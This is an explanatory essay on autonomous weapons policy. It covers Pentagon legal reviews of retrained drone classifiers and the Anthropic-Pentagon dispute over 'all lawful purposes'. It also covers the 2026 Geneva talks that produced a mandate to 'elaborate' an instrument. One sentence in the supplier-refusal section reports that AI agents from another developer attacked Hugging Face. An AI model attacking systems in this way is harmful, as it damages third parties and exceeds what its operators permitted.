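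A later text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and on research and testing include sections on autonomy for uncrewed ships and on autonomous defences against small drones, but not the Senate committee's framework. The framework may still be elsewhere in the bill. The House Armed Services Committee, for instance, put its update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems in Section 1513. The bill had not yet passed at that date, so the Senate's rules were only a proposal and the directive remained in force.

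### Does retrained software need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers do this review, and no outside body has to approve the result. States rarely publish these reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires lawyers to do a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before fielding.

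Lawyers can review a rifle once because it will work the same way next year. But whether a drone with a trained classifier is lawful in a particular place depends partly on how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. Retraining can change that rate without visibly changing the drone, and the earlier review then covers software that is no longer in use.

But reviewing every update in full would cause delays. If engineers retrained the software weekly and each review took 30 days, the newest approved version would always be at least four weeks old. Maven's engineers retrained models overnight for Ukraine, and such reviews would have kept those models out of use for weeks.

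The Pentagon's directive calls for a legal review when the armed forces modify an autonomous weapon. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Scharre considers this addition especially important.

If officials approved a drone for use against tanks, adding vans to its targets would clearly require a new senior review, while adding new encryption to its radio would not. It is harder to say whether retraining the drone to stop confusing tanks with one model of tractor would require a review. Its purpose and targets would be the same, but the new version might confuse tanks with something else. Lowering the drone's confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 could endanger more people than a new algorithm would, even though it may look like a minor change.

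Lawyers could handle many of these cases by approving a range of updates in advance. They might allow engineers to retrain the drone for the same targets and terrain if each new version produces no more false positives than the approved one on a large set of stored images. Engineers could then correct faults within a day. This would work only if the test images resembled the place where the drone was going, so a move from desert to snow should still require a new legal review.

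### Britain, China and France

Other governments tend to renounce "fully autonomous" weapons while keeping the right to build weapons that select their own targets. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It explained that people could control such a weapon by supervising it as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. The second option is close to the American position.

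In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China said the weapons that concerned it would be lethal, act without any human control throughout their task, be impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A state could renounce weapons that fit this description, or Britain's 2017 definition, and give up very little.

In 2021, the ethics committee of France's armed forces ministry recommended that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond the limits set for them. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, as long as commanders kept control.

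All these policies could permit the drone that searches a road for tanks, as long as a commander has set its area, time and target class and its software doesn't rewrite itself. The American policy names the officials who must approve the drone and lists what they must check. This protects civilians more than a promise not to build machines that nobody wants, even though the American policy looks the most permissive because it renounces nothing.

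### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general-purpose language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic said the armed forces and other security agencies used its models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

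American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using the model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict how they used it. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies, but it refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

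On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to move to other products.

Anthropic challenged these measures on 9 March in a federal district court in California and a federal appeals court in Washington. The California judge granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's action while it considered the case.

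The two courts reached opposite results on two designations made under different laws. In August the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

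### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use the software for any lawful purpose. The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If a commander relies on software to plan an operation, a supplier that restricts the software partway through could put soldiers in danger. There is also a democratic argument for letting the government decide, since voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company.

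Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A company that trains a model knows a good deal about how it fails, and engineers in other industries would be expected to warn customers against uses they thought unsafe. Amodei's warning looked more reasonable after agents from a different developer attacked Hugging Face in July.

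The phrase "all lawful purposes" was central because American law and policy permit autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had agreed to it, the company would have had to rely on Directive 3000.09 to keep an unreliable model out of a weapon. The directive's tests are serious and would probably stop an obviously unsuitable model. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the rules without Anthropic's consent.

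The Pentagon's worry about depending on Anthropic is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from working with Anthropic. Officials could answer that a contractor's product might contain Claude and expose the armed forces to the same risk of interference. But a narrower rule that barred Claude only from products the Pentagon uses in operations would have met that concern.

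The immediate stakes for autonomous weapons were smaller than the dispute suggested. The Congressional Research Service reported in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. Small drones find tanks with image classifiers that are much smaller than frontier models, and armies can get those elsewhere. Anthropic's exclusion also wouldn't stop an officer from using Claude to list targets and then approving each one in 20 seconds, because a person would formally make the decision.

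One company's refusal also has little effect if its competitors accept the work. A refusal can delay a use if the company's model is much better for it than any other, and it can force a public argument, as Anthropic's did. Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service lists Congress's options as writing the directive's requirements into law, requiring more notifications, or refusing to fund particular uses of AI.

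## Will states agree on binding international rules?

States probably won't agree on binding rules at the UN by the end of 2028, because the United States and Russia oppose them and either can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Most members want a treaty and could negotiate one outside the convention, though the main military powers would probably not join.

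### From the first talks to a draft text

The CCW's rules are in separate protocols, each on a problem such as mines or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They created the current expert group at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025).

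In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The principles aren't binding, and they don't specify how much control a person must have. Two years later the group could not agree on much more. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 countries, said that the end of that year's work "disappointed us deeply".

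In 2023 the members gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning parts of a text that might or might not become a treaty. A United Nations transcript gives a total of 30 days of formal meetings, during which the Dutch chair repeatedly revised the rolling text. The number of states calling the text a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

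Pressure also came from outside the CCW. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, a call that delegates repeated at UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Weeks later the General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a vote, adopted a resolution on the subject, which Atlas of Wars reported was the first.

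The committee has voted on a resolution every year since, with 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Support was broad from the start and has hardly changed, but the wording has become stronger. Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 resolution merely encouraged "further exchanges". The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that five states voted against the 2026 resolution and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023.

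### Prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could control or use lawfully, and to restrict all others. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes that the restrictions limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ICRC also wants to ban any autonomous weapon that targets people directly. The expert group did not include this ban in the text it adopted in September 2026, which campaigners considered a major omission, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

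The table applies both versions to some of the drones that armies have or want.

| Weapon | Two-part proposal | With the ICRC's ban on targeting people |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an empty road for tanks for 15 minutes | Allowed within the limits | Allowed within the limits |
| Drone that searches a whole province for tanks for six hours | The limits on area and duration would probably forbid it | The same |
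| Drone that searches a stretch of the front for soldiers | Allowed if its users can keep it under control and within the law | Prohibited |
| Drone that follows a soldier its pilot has marked | Not covered | Not covered |

The law of war already prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective, so a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully would change what armies do only if states agreed on which weapons those are. In early 2026 they were still far from agreeing. Reaching Critical Will records that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any that do not allow meaningful human control, while others complained that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability and reliability.

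The ICRC's proposed ban is much clearer, since it depends on the target profile rather than a forecast of how the weapon will behave. Armies would also give up more under it. Infantry do much of the attacking in Ukraine, and a force short of pilots would like drones that could stop infantry. If such drones could sometimes be used lawfully, as Wood believes, the ban would take away a lawful weapon. States accepted a similar restriction in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers even though soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants.

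Even so, the ban would not cover most of today's drone killings, because a human pilot chooses the target. It might also miss a drone that attacks vans, including vans full of soldiers, because the drone's target profile describes an object rather than a person. The limits on types of target would have to cover that case.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposals for what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the committee that would write the mandate, proposed 30 days over two years. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, a digest of news coverage, reports that the United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding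 agreement, while Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave the legal force of the result open.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak. Much of the bargaining then happened in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of it. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports is hallway talk, but other coverage supports the main points.

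| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", all still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
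| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. He reportedly also objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which would at least have established that the instrument must forbid something.

The legal news site Jurist reports that, under the conference's draft final document, the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW's members will have to make that choice by consensus too.

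### How many states want a treaty?

The usual figure for how many states support a binding instrument is 98, from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A government willing to negotiate may still dislike the result, so the number of firm supporters is probably lower. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

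The coalition said in August that more than 120 countries had indicated support for a binding treaty, a count that probably includes statements made elsewhere and countries outside the CCW. The 163 votes at the General Assembly were for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. None of these figures measures how many states would ratify a finished treaty.

Fewer states oppose binding rules, but they include some of the largest arms producers. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Two EU diplomats quoted in Semblen's digest said Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were also resisting them.

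The American and Russian governments both argue that existing law is enough. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both governments are right that an indiscriminate attack is already illegal, whatever weapon is used. But lawyers who accept the same treaties disagree about whether a crew may launch a drone without knowing which object it will hit, how much doubt should stop an attack, and whether software may do the checking. A new protocol could settle these questions. Voluntary guidelines could also answer them, but a government could drop those as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

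A better argument for caution is that the technology is changing quickly, so a detailed rule might soon be out of date. That is a reason to write general limits on targets, area and time, which don't depend on how a classifier works, but it is a weak reason to wait five years.

### Was the outcome progress?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that calls it "a significant step forward". Switzerland had wanted more, and in 2025 it supported launching negotiations based on the rolling text. It defends the compromise by saying that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible.

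Thöni told AFP that the next phase should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This is the two-part proposal in outline, but the mandate commits no one to it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also called the outcome a significant achievement, but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty".

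Campaigners thought the agreement to hold more talks was mostly empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called it "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged states to take the issue to another forum. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse".

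The diplomat's assessment seems about right, since the group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to draft the instrument. The wording "consider and formulate", which was still an option on Thursday, would have kept the group at the earlier stage.

The word "elaborate" matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. The cybercrime resolution, however, named a convention as the goal. Losing the word "protocol" was therefore the more serious defeat for supporters of a treaty, since they will have to win the argument about legal force again in 2028, against the same governments and under the same rule.

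### One objection is enough

A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could let the others adopt one and stay out. By blocking it, Russia also prevents the others from binding themselves through the CCW. That effect is missing from the usual defence of the CCW's consensus rule, which is that rules on weapons are of little use unless the states that have the weapons accept them.

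Members can use the rule to stop discussion as well as decisions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes earlier meetings at which states refused to confirm the rules of procedure, kept observers out or insisted on meeting informally. Finding a country willing to chair the Review Conference had been difficult.

The CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ICRC cites this as the model for autonomous weapons. But few armies badly needed blinding lasers, while many now want drones that keep working when the enemy jams them.

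The record since then is poor. The members adopted their latest protocol, on unexploded munitions left after wars, in 2003. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats a claim from the Guardian that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The claim overlooks the 2003 protocol, though that protocol mainly covers clearing munitions and bans no weapon.

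An unwilling state can also resist by disputing definitions, because a protocol has to define which weapons it covers before anyone can tell what it forbids. Or delegations could agree too easily on a definition as narrow as China's 2018 description, which would not require any army to give up any drones.

### Checking software that can change overnight

Even governments that want a treaty would need a way to tell whether another country had broken it. Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for traces of nerve gas. But a software update can turn a drone that only follows marked targets into one that searches for targets by itself, with no change to its hardware, and another update can reverse this within minutes.

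If an army had 10,000 drones and put forbidden software on 100 of them, inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. This would be a good check on hardware, but the army could load permitted software on every drone before the inspectors came and restore the forbidden software after they left.

Inspectors could instead record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. They could then check whether drones in storage still carried that version, but not what engineers loaded the night before an attack.

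Even reading a drone's software would not always show whether a state is complying, because a single setting may determine whether the drone suggests soldiers as targets to its pilot, which the ICRC's proposed ban would allow, or attacks them on its own, which it would forbid. The limits on where and for how long a drone can operate are also settings, so the rules that would do most to protect civilians are among the hardest to verify.

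Some checks are still feasible. States could publish how they review new weapons, keep flight records that nobody can alter undetected, and give those records to investigators after a suspicious attack. Pilots and engineers could also reveal a large secret programme.

Governments have signed treaties with weaker safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Most other members appear to have complied. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably work in much the same way. It would restrain governments that meant to comply and give the rest of the world a standard to hold violators to. A country that expects to fight a violator may not find that good enough.

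### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of weapons bans have negotiated outside the CCW before. In 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to write a separate treaty, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2007 Norway began a similar effort on cluster munitions, after the CCW had failed to start negotiations on a ban, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. No single country could veto either text. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

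The landmine treaty still achieved a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the United States, though outside the treaty, used almost none in the two decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Public revulsion was part of the reason. Doctors and deminers could show what mines did to people, and it was clear what counted as a mine.

Campaigners would find it harder to create the same revulsion against autonomous drones, because victims and investigators can rarely show that software chose the target. A drone maker could keep selling the same airframe and say that a person always chooses the target.

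The dangers of a treaty without the main powers are also clearer than they were in 1997. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023. European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over Russian threats, according to ThePrint. Those governments decided that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon that their most likely enemy was using. They would object to giving up drones that attack infantry autonomously for the same reason, and perhaps more strongly, since such drones could make up for a shortage of soldiers.

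States would give up less under a treaty that restricted autonomous weapons without banning them all. They could keep anti-missile guns and drones that hunt tanks in places without civilians, and give up only the drones that search for people. Allies that fight beside American forces would need a clause on joint operations, as the members of the cluster munitions treaty did.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. States could start one without first walking out of the CCW talks. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. If the expert group has a good draft by 2028 and one or two states refuse to make it binding, the majority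 could take that draft to the General Assembly too.

That gives treaty supporters a reason to stay in the talks, but it also gives their opponents a reason to weaken the draft. Starting separate negotiations now would avoid that risk but might lose Britain, France and Germany, which were prepared in November to negotiate without first settling whether the result would be legally binding. Losing them would matter more than gaining another dozen signatures from countries that have no such weapons, because the three have large armed forces and companies such as Helsing that sell attack drones to others.
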